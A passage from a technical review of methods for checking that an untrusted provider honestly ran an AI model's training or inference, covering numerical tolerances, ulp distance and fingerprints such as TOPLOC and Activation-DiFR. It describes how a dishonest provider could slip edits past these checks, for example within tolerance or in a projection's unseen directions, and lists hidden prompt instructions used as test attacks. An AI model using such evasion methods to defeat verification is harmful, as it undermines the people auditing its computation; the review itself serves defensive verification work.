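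Nguyen and colleagues also draw the segments at random instead of taking the largest updates, so a provider can't avoid a check by reporting small updates. Their check rejected every run in which the provider had flipped the signs of some gradients or corrupted some training data, even when only 10% were affected, because these edits alter every step. If a provider invents 10% of the segments, the verifier needs 29 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. When an edit was confined to a single segment, ten draws had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including it, depending on the length of the run.

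Dividing by the movement doesn't remove the noise, though. On the classifier whose tolerance reached 0.84, a provider could have shifted the final weights by most of the distance that training had moved them. The largest models in these tests had about 500,000 weights, so it is unclear what the margins would be for a large language model.

Jiang and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each set of activations and gradients. They were looking for accidental bugs in software that spreads training over many GPUs, where the usual evidence arrives late. With one real bug, the training loss took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3% from the correct run. Their method compares the intermediate numbers after a single step:

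1. Run a trusted single-GPU version of the model.
2. Run it again with the inputs changed by about one rounding error, and record the relative ℓ2 error at each point in the network. This estimates how much the network amplifies ordinary rounding.
3. Run the many-GPU version on the original inputs and flag every point where its error exceeds a threshold based on that estimate.

A fixed threshold would fail because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, and different parts of a model use different number formats. The method detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training library. To find where a bug starts, it gives each component the same fresh inputs in both versions, so an error in one layer can't spread to the next. Replaying a provider's tokens similarly prevents early differences from spreading.

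These results concern bugs, so they provide little evidence about a provider that tries to stay below the threshold. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies relative ℓ2 errors to untrusted providers, with a tolerance that depends on the number format.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of percentiles instead of a single number. The verifier re-runs a stretch of training, then computes gradients at its own final weights and at the provider's, using the same batch of data. It takes 23 percentiles of the sizes of the differences between the two gradients, from the 1st to the 100th. Each percentile has its own limit, based on honest runs across several types of GPU and multiplied by three for safety. Absolute and relative differences have separate sets of limits, and the provider has to stay within all of them.

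They give two reasons for the change. First, an ℓ2 norm is only one summary of the whole curve of percentiles, and many different curves have the same norm. In the earlier example, one entry that differs by 1 and 10,000 entries that differ by 0.01 give the same norm but very different percentiles.

The second reason is that weight changes with the same norm can affect the model very differently. For a small weight change, the resulting gradient difference is approximately the change multiplied by the curvature of the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). If the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in one direction than in another, a step of the same length produces a gradient difference about a hundred times larger in the sharper direction.

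Su and colleagues tested both kinds of check against a provider that pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the tolerance allows. They calibrated an ℓ2 limit on the weights with the same honest runs. The attack generally got past this limit more often as the gap between checkpoints grew, but it never succeeded against the percentile limits. With limits taken from the first 100 steps and no safety factor, the verifier rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Reusing one dataset's limits on another was less reliable, with a worst-case rejection rate of 1.1% even after applying the safety factor.

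Percentiles take longer to compute than a norm. For a component with 24.9 million weights, they took 7.3 seconds per check. Randomly sampling 200,000 entries cut this to 0.035 seconds and gave nearly the same limits.

Comparing gradients can also miss changes that a weight norm would catch. If the loss is almost flat in some direction for the batch being checked, a provider can move the weights in that direction and barely change the gradient, even if the move affects the model's answers to other inputs. Su and colleagues therefore claim to detect only edits that show up in the gradients.

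## Element-by-element measures: largest error and units in the last place

An average can hide one badly wrong number among many good ones. If a provider raises a single logit by 4, the mean absolute error over the 128,256 logits of Llama 3.1 8B goes up by only about 0.00003, but the model may now pick a different token. An element-by-element check limits the error in every entry and rejects the result if any entry exceeds its limit. It can also help locate the problem. When a comparison fails, PyTorch's *torch.testing* reports how many entries exceeded the limit and the position of the largest error.

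### Absolute, relative and mixed limits

Here a is one of the provider's numbers and b is the verifier's number for the same entry. The maximum absolute error is the largest |a − b| over all entries, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the difference. It treats an error of 0.01 the same way whether b is 0.001 or 1,000. The maximum relative error is the largest |a − b| / |b|. It adjusts for the size of each entry, but it can be large when b is near zero, even if the difference is negligible. For example, if b is 0.000000001 and a is 0.000000002, the relative error is 100%. A vector of thousands of activations nearly always has some entries like this, and they tend to determine the maximum.

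The usual compromise is a mixed rule, which accepts an entry if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for small entries and the relative tolerance, rtol, for large ones. Both numpy.allclose and PyTorch's assert_close use this rule. PyTorch has different defaults for each number format, including fp16, a 16-bit format with 10 mantissa bits:

| Format | rtol | atol | Value of b at which both terms are equal |
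|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.000625 |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| fp32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 7.7 |
| fp64 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 1 |

If the two sides use different formats, PyTorch takes the larger of the two tolerances.

In fp32, the absolute term is larger than the relative term for every value below 7.7 in magnitude (last column). Gradients can be far smaller than that, and if every entry is below 0.00001 in magnitude, a provider could submit a vector of zeros and pass with the default settings. NumPy's default atol is smaller, at 0.00000001, but its documentation warns of the same problem, since the defaults still accept 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as close.

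NumPy's documentation also notes that the rule is not symmetric, because only b affects the limit. The verifier should use its own number as b so that the provider can't influence the limit.

NaN ("not a number") needs a separate test. When a calculation overflows, later steps can produce NaN. A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so a program that rejects a result only if the error is greater than the tolerance will accept NaN. PyTorch's function rejects it by default. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, whose largest number is 65,504. The activations exceeded that limit, and 80% of the saved vectors contained NaN.

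### Units in the last place

A natural unit for rounding error is the unit in the last place, or ulp, which is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) uses three-digit decimals as an example. If a calculation gives 0.0312 and the exact answer is 0.0314, the error is 2 ulps. Rounding an exact answer to the nearest floating-point number causes an error of at most half an ulp.

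The size of an ulp grows with the number. In bf16 it is 0.0078125 between 1 and 2, twice that between 2 and 4, and 0.5 between 64 and 128. Within each range the ulp stays fixed while the numbers double, so one ulp is 0.78% of 1 but only 0.39% of a number just under 2. Because of this variation, which Goldberg calls "wobble", an error in ulps converts to a relative error only to within a factor of two.

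The definition of a unit in the last place (ulp) is slightly ambiguous. Muller (2005), in *On the definition of ulp(x)*, traces the term to William Kahan in 1960 and compares several later versions. They differ only next to powers of two, where the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers changes size. For example, 1.001 lies between the bf16 numbers 1 and 1.0078125, but the two bf16 numbers nearest to it are 1 and 0.99609375, which are half as far apart.

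- Kahan uses the gap between the two floating-point numbers nearest to the value. For 1.001, these are 0.99609375 and 1, so the ulp is 0.00390625.
- John Harrison uses the gap between the closest numbers on either side. These are 1 and 1.0078125, so the ulp is 0.0078125.
- Goldberg's definition also gives 0.0078125 here. At exactly 1 it still does, whereas Harrison's drops to 0.00390625.

A tolerance of one ulp can therefore be twice as strict under one definition as under another. The verifier's choice of which value's ulp to use matters more. Muller argues against using the ulp of the approximation, since a poor approximation can have a large ulp. Suppose the exact answer is 1.0078125 in bf16. An answer of 1.9921875 is off by 126 of its own ulps, and an answer of 2.015625 is off by only 64.5 of its own. The second answer's measured error is about half as large, even though it is further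 from the exact answer. A verifier avoids this problem by using the ulp of its own result.

### Counting the numbers in between

Another option is to count the representable numbers between the two results. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) defines the ulp error this way and calls its base-2 logarithm "bits of error". Its count includes both endpoints, so two adjacent numbers have an error of 2. Most programs instead count the steps from one number to the other, which gives 0 for identical numbers and 1 for adjacent ones. The figures below follow that convention.

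Computing the distance takes very little work. A floating-point number stores its sign first, then its exponent, then its mantissa. As Dawson (2012), in *In-depth*, explains, neighbouring floating-point numbers therefore have neighbouring bit patterns when a program reads those patterns as integers. The procedure is:

1. Read the bits of each number as an integer.
2. If the number is negative, remove the sign bit and put a minus sign in front of the remaining integer.
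3. Subtract one integer from the other and take the absolute value.

Suppose the verifier gets 0.984375 in bf16 and the provider reports 1.015625:

| Value | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | As an integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.984375 | 0 | 01111110 | 1111100 | 16,252 |
| 1.015625 | 0 | 01111111 | 0000010 | 16,258 |

The ulp distance is 6. There are four steps from 0.984375 to 1, and two more cover the same distance above 1, where the gaps are twice as wide. Counting steps also avoids the odd result from comparing bits, because 1 and the next bf16 number down are only one step apart.

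Dawson adds 0.1 ten times in fp32 and gets about 1.00000012 instead of 1. Read as integers, the bit patterns of these two values are 1,065,353,217 and 1,065,353,216, so the sum is one unit in the last place from 1.

### Where ulp distance works

Ulp distance is a good measure for a single arithmetic operation. The floating-point standard requires additions, multiplications and divisions to return the correctly rounded exact result, so the error is at most half an ulp at any scale. Functions such as the exponential are harder to round correctly, and according to *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026), their implementations often come with an ulp error bound instead. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) tests such functions by searching for the input with the largest ulp error. The tester doesn't need to choose an atol or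 rtol, because a limit of 2 ulps is about equally strict for an output of 0.001 and an output of 1,000.

A typical activation stays within a few ulps even after many operations. Khatri ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the same prompts with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. For the Llama activations, the median relative ℓ2 error from changing the batch size was 1.3% in bf16 and 0.17% in fp16. This ratio of about eight matches fp16's three extra mantissa bits. The typical entry moved by 2 to 4 ulps in both formats.

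PyTorch's default tolerance for bf16 allows only about two steps at 1 and four steps just below 2. If a typical entry moves by 2 to 4 steps in an honest re-execution, some of the thousands of entries in a layer will almost certainly exceed the default. The defaults are therefore too strict for comparing whole bf16 forward passes, but too loose for small fp32 gradients.

### Where ulp distance misleads

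Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can turn a small rounding error into a huge ulp distance. In Goldberg's example with three-digit decimals, b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, and the exact value of b² − 4ac is 0.0292. But b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac rounds to 11.1, so the computed answer is 0.1, which is off by 70 ulps. The subtraction itself was exact, but it removed the digits that the two numbers shared and left mostly rounding error.

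The effect is far stronger when the correct answer is zero. In Dawson's example, the sum was one step from 1. Subtracting 1 leaves about 0.00000012, which Dawson calculates is 872,415,232 steps from zero, because fp32 has very many numbers close to zero. Doubling an fp32 number moves it by only 8,388,608 steps, so by this measure the harmless error is about a hundred times as bad as an activation twice its correct size. Sums inside a neural network often contain positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so a verifier should expect some entries like this from an honest run.

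A change of sign causes the same problem, because the count includes every representable number between the two values. In bf16, 0.0009765625 and its negative are 29,952 steps apart, while 1 and −1 are 32,512 steps apart. The second gap is about a thousand times larger, but its ulp distance is only 9% greater. Dawson considers ulp comparisons across signs meaningless and treats such pairs as unequal, apart from +0 and −0.

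The distance in ulps also depends on the format. Each bf16 ulp covers 65,536 fp32 ulps, because fp32 has 16 more mantissa bits. If a verifier converts bf16 activations to fp32 before counting, a difference of 3 ulps between honest runs becomes 196,608. The verifier therefore has to state the format along with any tolerance in ulps. The same tolerance may not suit every format, since changing the batch size moved activations by a few tens of ulps when Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in fp32.

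*BMOA* (2026), a study of how compiler settings change numerical results, found two cases with the same ulp distance whose absolute differences were four orders of magnitude apart. The largest ulp distance in its table came from a cancellation, and the changed result was closer to the exact answer. So even a very large ulp distance between two runs doesn't show which is less accurate.

For values near zero, Dawson recommends first accepting any pair whose absolute difference is below a small limit, then counting ulps only for the other pairs. The limit should depend on the size of the numbers subtracted to produce these values, which a verifier can't determine from the result alone. Some checks on activations avoid this problem by comparing exponents and mantissas only for the largest entries.

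### Measuring the tolerance

Developers often choose tolerances by guesswork. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured what correct GPU kernels actually need. For each type of operation and number format, Sarkar ran a correct kernel on many inputs and compared it with a 64-bit reference. The new absolute tolerance was the 95th percentile of the largest errors in these runs, multiplied by 1.5. It was usually far smaller than the existing one:

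| Operation and format | Existing tolerance | Measured tolerance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, fp16 | 0.05 | 0.0000229 | 2,184 |
| Softmax, fp16 | 0.02 | 0.0000229 | 874 |
| Matrix multiplication, fp32 | 0.05 | 0.000916 | 55 |
| Layer normalization, fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.0000136 | 7 |

Sarkar then tested both sets of tolerances on seven faulty kernels with mistakes typical of code written by language models. The check caught 82.4% of faulty results, up from 73.2%. Detection improved most for softmax kernels that failed only at certain input sizes, rising from 28% to 66% on one of them in fp16.

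The tighter tolerances rejected 20 of 1,882 correct results, whereas the old ones rejected none. Most of the rejected results came from operations whose errors were normally tiny but occasionally much larger. All the runs used one type of GPU, so a verifier would need to repeat the measurements on every type it will accept.

### The trouble with a maximum

Those 20 rejections come from a general weakness of the maximum, which depends on the single worst entry. The more entries there are, the larger the worst one tends to be. If honest errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the typical values are:

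| Number of entries | Largest error | 99th percentile of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.8σ | 2.6σ |
| 1 million | 5.0σ | 2.6σ |
| 1 billion | 6.2σ | 2.6σ |

The largest error tends to grow with the number of entries compared, so a tolerance that works for single tokens may be too strict for whole replies. A 500-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B has about 2 million last-layer activations. If errors are Gaussian, the typical maximum grows slowly with the number of entries. If the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t², a hundred times as many entries makes the typical maximum ten times as large.

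Rare large errors in honest runs are a bigger problem. Suppose one honest run in 10,000 contains an error 100 times larger than the usual maximum. A verifier that calibrates on 50 runs has a 99.5% chance of missing such an error, and may later accuse an honest provider when one occurs. If one of the 50 runs does contain such an error, the tolerance becomes 100 times looser for every later check.

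Checking only the largest error also doesn't limit how many entries are wrong. If the tolerance is 0.0001, a provider can shift all 4,096 activations by 0.0001 and pass, even if noise in an honest run rarely moves more than a few of them that far.

### Percentile profiles in TAO

Yao and colleagues address this in TAO by limiting the whole distribution of errors, as *OVIG* does for gradients. They split a model into operators, such as matrix multiplication and softmax, and make a separate profile for each one. The models they tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. The calibration has four steps:

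1. Run the model on the same 50 inputs on four types of GPU.
2. For each pair of GPUs, compute the absolute and relative error of every entry in the operator's output. A tiny constant in the denominator of the relative error prevents division by zero.
3. Sort the errors and record 22 percentiles: the 1st, every fifth one from the 5th to the 95th, the 99th and the 100th, which is the maximum.
4. For each percentile, take the largest value over all inputs and pairs of GPUs, and multiply it by three.

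Each operator then has 44 limits, half for absolute errors and half for relative errors. To check a provider, the verifier computes the same 44 figures from the provider's output and its own, divides each by its limit, and flags the operator if any ratio exceeds 1. Suppose the limit is 0.000001 for the 50th percentile and 0.0001 for the maximum. A provider can change a few entries by 0.0001, but about half of all entries have to stay within 0.000001.

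Percentiles also work when outputs vary in size. A longer prompt gives an operator's output more entries, so the verifier can't fix a limit for each entry in advance, but every output has a 50th percentile.

The verifier needs to run the operator on the same inputs that the provider used, or it would attribute earlier errors to that operator. As in *Verde*, the two sides narrow a dispute down to one operator whose inputs they both accept, but the verifier looks for the first output outside the limits instead of the first mismatched hash. The whole search takes the verifier between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass.

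### Measured limits and worst-case bounds

At that last operator, TAO can use either the measured limits or a worst-case bound from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, the worst-case error is at most

γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error from one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. For n = 4,096, γ is about 0.00024. Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average to zero. It replaces γ with about 4u√n, or 0.000015, and holds with at least 99.93% probability.

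These bounds need no calibration and apply to any hardware that follows the standard, but they are very loose for transformers because positive and negative errors largely cancel. On Qwen3-8B, most measured errors were between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while most theoretical bounds were between 0.001 and 0.01. The gap was similar on the language model BERT-large, where the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured errors. On the image classifier ResNet-152, the bounds and measured errors were both around 0.00001, so measuring gave little improvement over the bounds.

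Yao and colleagues then tested edits designed to change the model's answer to a chosen wrong one while staying within each set of limits. They grouped the wrong answers by how far each was from winning. The table gives the highest success rate in any group:

| Model | Measured percentiles, times three | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
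| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

The 2.4% on Qwen3-8B is for the tighter of the two theoretical bounds. Under that bound, failed attempts closed up to 40% of the gap to the wrong answer on average, compared with 11% under the percentile limits. The percentile limits caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs.

These results are strong, but zero successes in 1,250 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. The edits also had to produce a chosen wrong answer, while a provider that wants to hide a message in the rounding noise might need only much smaller changes. When two tokens are nearly tied, permitted noise alone can change the output, so Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-breaking rule in advance.

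All the tests ran in fp32. Many providers serve models in bf16, where rounding steps are 65,536 times larger, so honest profiles would presumably be much wider. That would give a dishonest provider more room to deviate undetected, and it's unclear whether the success rate would stay at 0%.

The calibration evidence is also weakest for the extreme values, which matter most to the check. Yao and colleagues show that the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles settle well within 50 inputs. For 90% of operators, the running median of these percentiles moved by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs. But the limits use the largest value over all inputs, not the median, and the 100th percentile is itself a maximum, so it remains sensitive to rare events in honest runs.

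The check still needs the 100th percentile because a provider could change any one entry in an output of 4,096 and barely move the other percentiles, so only the maximum would reveal the change. Multiplying by three leaves some margin for rare events, but errors on new GPUs or kernels may still exceed the limits. Yao and colleagues suggest approving hardware and software configurations in advance and recalibrating when honest providers adopt new ones.

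## Comparing a compressed sample of the activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that storing Llama 3.1 70B's last-layer activations in full for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes. A provider can instead store a small sample, usually called a fingerprint. TOPLOC keeps the largest activations, whereas Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues propose, keeps a few random mixtures of all the activations.

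### Keeping the largest entries

TOPLOC works as follows:

1. The provider finds the 128 activations in the last layer with the largest absolute values. It does this once for the prompt and once for every 32 new tokens.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial and sends the coefficients.
3. The verifier replays the provider's tokens and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. At each of its own positions, the verifier evaluates the polynomial to get the provider's value. If the two exponents differ, it counts a mismatch. If they agree, it records the absolute difference between the mantissas.
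5. For bf16, it rejects the result if there are more than 38 exponent mismatches, if the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10, or if the median exceeds 8.

An earlier version of the paper gave the exponent tolerance as 90, the number of exponents that must match. The version published at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, counts mismatches instead, which amounts to the same rule, and keeps the other two tolerances.

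The polynomial takes less space than a plain list, which would need 4 bytes for each position and 2 for each value, or 768 bytes for 128 points. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through those points, and its 128 coefficients take 256 bytes. Two more bytes record how to map the positions into a 16-bit range. Ong and colleagues therefore store 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 MB for all its last-layer activations.

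The arithmetic uses remainders of whole numbers, so the encoding adds no rounding error. Suppose a provider keeps only two entries, at positions 3 and 5, whose bit patterns read as the integers 2 and 6, and does all arithmetic modulo 11. The polynomial 2x + 7 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and 7. At position 3 the polynomial gives 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, and at position 5 it gives 17, which leaves 6.

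If the verifier's second-largest entry is at position 4 instead, the polynomial gives 15, or 4 after taking the remainder. That number is unrelated to the provider's activation at position 4. A disagreement about which entries are largest therefore usually causes an exponent mismatch. Honest runs also produce mismatches when two close values lie on either side of a power of two. For example, 0.984375 and 1.015625 are 6 bf16 steps apart, but their exponents differ.

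When the exponents agree, the mantissa difference is the distance in ulps. A mean difference of 10 corresponds to a typical error of 4% to 8%. This is still well below the average difference of about 43 between two unrelated bf16 mantissas, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127.

### Are large activations more stable?

TOPLOC assumes that rounding disturbs small activations more than large ones. A small activation is often what remains after larger numbers nearly cancel, and it may come out as exactly zero in one run but not in another. To test this, Ong and colleagues compared exponents at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B:

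| Largest entries compared | Exponents that differ | Differ by more than 1 | Differ by 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.80% | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.51% | 17 | 1 |
| 256 | 1.93% | 53 | 1 |
| 512 | 2.08% | 112 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1.21% | 496 | 2 |
| 2,048 | 2.41% | 1,916 | 6 |
| 4,096 (all) | 8.51% | 101,545 | 16,071 |

The last two columns are counts over all 2,000 replies. An exponent difference of 100 means the two values differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so in practice one of them is zero or extremely close to it. All but 6 of the 16,071 such cases involved the smaller half of the activations, so the assumption holds well on this model.

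Keeping fewer entries doesn't always lower the error rate, though. It is higher for 64 entries than for 128, perhaps because a small set has a larger share of entries near the cutoff, which can drop out in another run. Mantissa errors also grow moderately over a long reply, because later tokens depend on stored results that contain earlier errors.

Ong and colleagues then looked for the worst honest cases. They generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts on three models, using an A100 and one or two RTX 4090 GPUs. They also tried every pairing of three attention kernels. The table gives the largest value of each measure:

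| | Exponent mismatches | Mean mantissa difference | Median mantissa difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across GPUs | 20 | 6.30 | 4 |
| Across attention kernels | 28 | 4.64 | 3 |
| Tolerance | 38 | 10 | 8 |

At least 100 of the 128 exponents matched in every honest run. Two pairings of provider and verifier reached the maximum of 28 mismatches, and surprisingly, both sides used the same kernel, FlashAttention, in one of them. The provider generates tokens one at a time while the verifier processes them all together, and that difference alone can apparently cause as much noise as a change of kernel.

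No honest run failed the check. But Ong and colleagues chose the tolerances after examining these errors, so we can't infer from this result how often the check would reject honest runs on other hardware.

### Which edits exceed the tolerances

Large edits were easy to detect. When the provider and verifier ran different models, at least 125 of the 128 exponents disagreed, even for two models with similar architectures. Ong and colleagues also had the provider add hidden instructions to the prompt:

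| Hidden instruction | Fewest exponent mismatches |
|---|---|
| Advertise a vitamin mix | 95 |
| Avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | 74 |
| "Always praise tacos." | 67 |

Even the four-token taco instruction caused far more than the 38 mismatches allowed.

To detect that a provider has used a lower precision than promised, a verifier has to compute at the promised precision or higher. If a provider promises fp32 but runs bf16, it passes when the verifier also runs bf16. When the verifier runs fp32, all the exponents may still match, but the mean mantissa difference is at least 27,892 fp32 steps. That is less than half of one bf16 step, but it is far above the fp32 tolerance of 256 steps, so the provider fails. Honest fp32 runs differed by at most 180 steps on average.

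The evidence is much weaker for smaller edits. In preliminary tests, Ong and colleagues could distinguish fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, from bf16 only by a small margin. They suspect a reliable check would need the same device and attention kernel on both sides, or a separate tolerance for each reply. They also expect minor prompt changes and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

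This follows from using one fixed tolerance for every model and set-up. An honest run can produce 28 mismatches, so the tolerance has to be higher than that, and an edit that typically causes 10 or 20 will pass. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed tolerance fails to detect quantization. When they kept TOPLOC's scores but calibrated the decision rule for each model, the scores separated 4-bit weights from honest runs within relatively few tokens.

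Ong and colleagues warn that a dishonest customer could also exploit a fixed tolerance by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors and using them to make an honest provider fail the check.

### Keeping a random mixture of all entries

TOPLOC detects an edit to a small activation only if the edit pushes it into the top 128. A random sample of 8 of the 4,096 entries would also miss an error in a single entry 99.8% of the time. Activation-DiFR instead sends a few weighted sums of all the activations.

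Let a be the provider's activation vector at one token, â the verifier's, and D their length. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where k is much smaller than D. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The provider computes f = Pa and sends these k numbers. The verifier replays the tokens, computes f̂ = Pâ, and takes the score

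‖f − f̂‖₂.

This operation is called a random projection. Here is a toy example with four activations and k = 2, where the two numbers sent are ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) and ½(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄):

| | Activations | Fingerprint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 0 | |
| Provider A | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 3.5, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Provider B | 4, 1, −1, 2 | 3, 0 | 0 |

Provider A changed one activation by 1, which changed both sums in the fingerprint. Provider B made a larger change, but its effects cancelled out, so neither sum changed.

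Cancellation like this is rare when the mixtures are random. Because projection is linear, f − f̂ equals P(a − â), so the score depends only on the difference between the two activation vectors. On average, k random perpendicular directions capture k/D of that difference's squared length. With k = 8 and D = 4,096, the fingerprints are typically about 1/23 as far apart as the full vectors. This constant factor doesn't matter, because it applies to honest and edited runs alike.

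For a fixed difference between two vectors with many entries, the projected length typically varies from one random matrix to another by a fraction of about 1/√(2k), which is 25% for k = 8 and 12.5% for k = 32. This fraction hardly depends on the number of entries in the original vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) shows that a k proportional to log n / ε² is enough to preserve every distance among n vectors to within a fraction ε.

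A 25% error is large for measuring a distance accurately, but it matters less if the edit makes the distance several times larger than honest noise. The verifier can also reduce the error by averaging the scores over several tokens, which helps most when the differences point in different directions at different tokens. If an edit always pushed the activations in the same direction and the projection matrix stayed the same, averaging would not remove the error from an unlucky projection.

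### Edits that a projection cannot see

With k = 8 and D = 4,096, the projection loses all information about 4,088 perpendicular directions. A provider that knows the seed can calculate an edit that lies entirely within those directions, as provider B's edit did. The provider still has to run the correct model, because it needs the correct activations, or at least their fingerprint, to know what to match.

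The information lost in compression matters more when someone wants to hide a change to trained weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes projecting a model's weights onto k fixed random directions at each training step and saving a hash of the results. The matrix for such a projection almost always has full spark, meaning that any k of its columns are linearly independent. An edit that leaves all k results unchanged must therefore alter at least k + 1 entries. Provider B had to alter only two because the first and third columns of the toy matrix are identical.

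The proposal adds random spot checks of individual entries, which are more likely to catch edits that change more entries. However, the guarantee covers only edits that leave the fingerprint exactly unchanged. If the verifier allows for rounding error when comparing projections, a small edit to a single weight can still pass.

### A direct comparison on a compressed cache

Karvonen and colleagues compared the two kinds of fingerprint on a case that TOPLOC's original tests did not cover, in which the provider stores the key-value cache in fp8 when it is supposed to use bf16. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them as the model writes a reply. Using fp8 halves the memory the cache needs but slightly changes all later activations.

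The verifier had to judge batches of 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues varied how many numbers each fingerprint contained, from 1 to 64, and how many of the 32 tokens had one. For each combination, they trained a simple classifier on the average score, so TOPLOC was not held to its published tolerances. The table gives the lowest cost, in bytes per token, at which each method reached a given AUC, counting only false positive rates below 1%. The first number in each pair is for Activation-DiFR and the second is for TOPLOC:

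| AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needed less data than TOPLOC in every case. With matching GPUs, it needed about half as much. With different GPUs and a target of 0.999, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. The reduction ranges from 43% to 86% across the table, although Karvonen and colleagues, who presented the method at ICML 2026, give a range of 25–75% in their conference abstract.

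The calculation counts one byte for each number sent, so 7.25 bytes per token means 232 numbers per batch, or 8 numbers from each of 29 tokens. TOPLOC's real encoding uses two bytes per number, so it would send more bytes than shown. If Activation-DiFR also used two bytes per number, the ratio between the methods would stay the same.

The GPU mattered more than the fingerprint. For Qwen3-30B-A3B at an AUC of 0.999, moving the provider from an H200 to an A100 increased the overhead of Activation-DiFR 26-fold and that of TOPLOC 57-fold. A verifier that can use the same type of GPU as the provider probably gains more from doing so than from switching to a better fingerprint.

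The verifier also needs more tokens to detect the compressed cache than to detect 4-bit weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR gave these results, again counting only false positive rates below 1%:

| Tokens | AUC, 4-bit weights | AUC, fp8 cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 16 | not reported as below 1.000 | 0.998 |

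For 4-bit weights, the AUC stayed at 1.000 from 4 tokens to 16.

These results favour the random mixture, but its designers produced them, and the cost comparison covers only one kind of edit. A few very large activations could also dominate an ℓ2 score, because it adds up absolute differences, whereas TOPLOC compares each value relative to its own size.

### Looking beyond the last layer

Both methods were tested on a single activation vector per token. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) question whether that is enough. They argue that TOPLOC misses edits that barely change the final activations, such as noise in early layers, low-rank changes to the weights, and prompts with a name or adjective swapped. In their test of 100 attacks with 10 random seeds each, TOPLOC detected 82.59% and their own method 96.02%. The detection rates were about equal on the taco prompts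 and differed most on altered prompts.

In this method, the provider commits to the activations of every layer before it knows which layers the verifier will check. The commitment is a short code that prevents the provider from changing the data later. The verifier then picks some layers, asks for individual entries and their inputs, recomputes those entries from the inputs and the weights, and checks that the results match within a tolerance. It favours the layers where changes affect the output most, but also picks some at random, since a provider that knew the selection rule could otherwise put its edits in layers that are never checked.

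The chance of detecting an edit depends on what share of a layer's entries it pushes outside the tolerance. Suppose the verifier checks a given layer half the time and draws 100 entries from it. If 1% of the layer's entries are outside the tolerance, the chance of catching the edit is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 32%. Checking takes 12 milliseconds without a GPU, while TOPLOC takes 81 milliseconds with one.

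I would not read too much into the exact detection rates, because the same table lists

 0% for comparing raw activations, which the text describes as a high-accuracy upper bound.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also has the provider commit to every activation. Its protocol then follows a random path from an output back to the input, and the provider reveals only the weights and activations along that path, together with the activations that feed into them.

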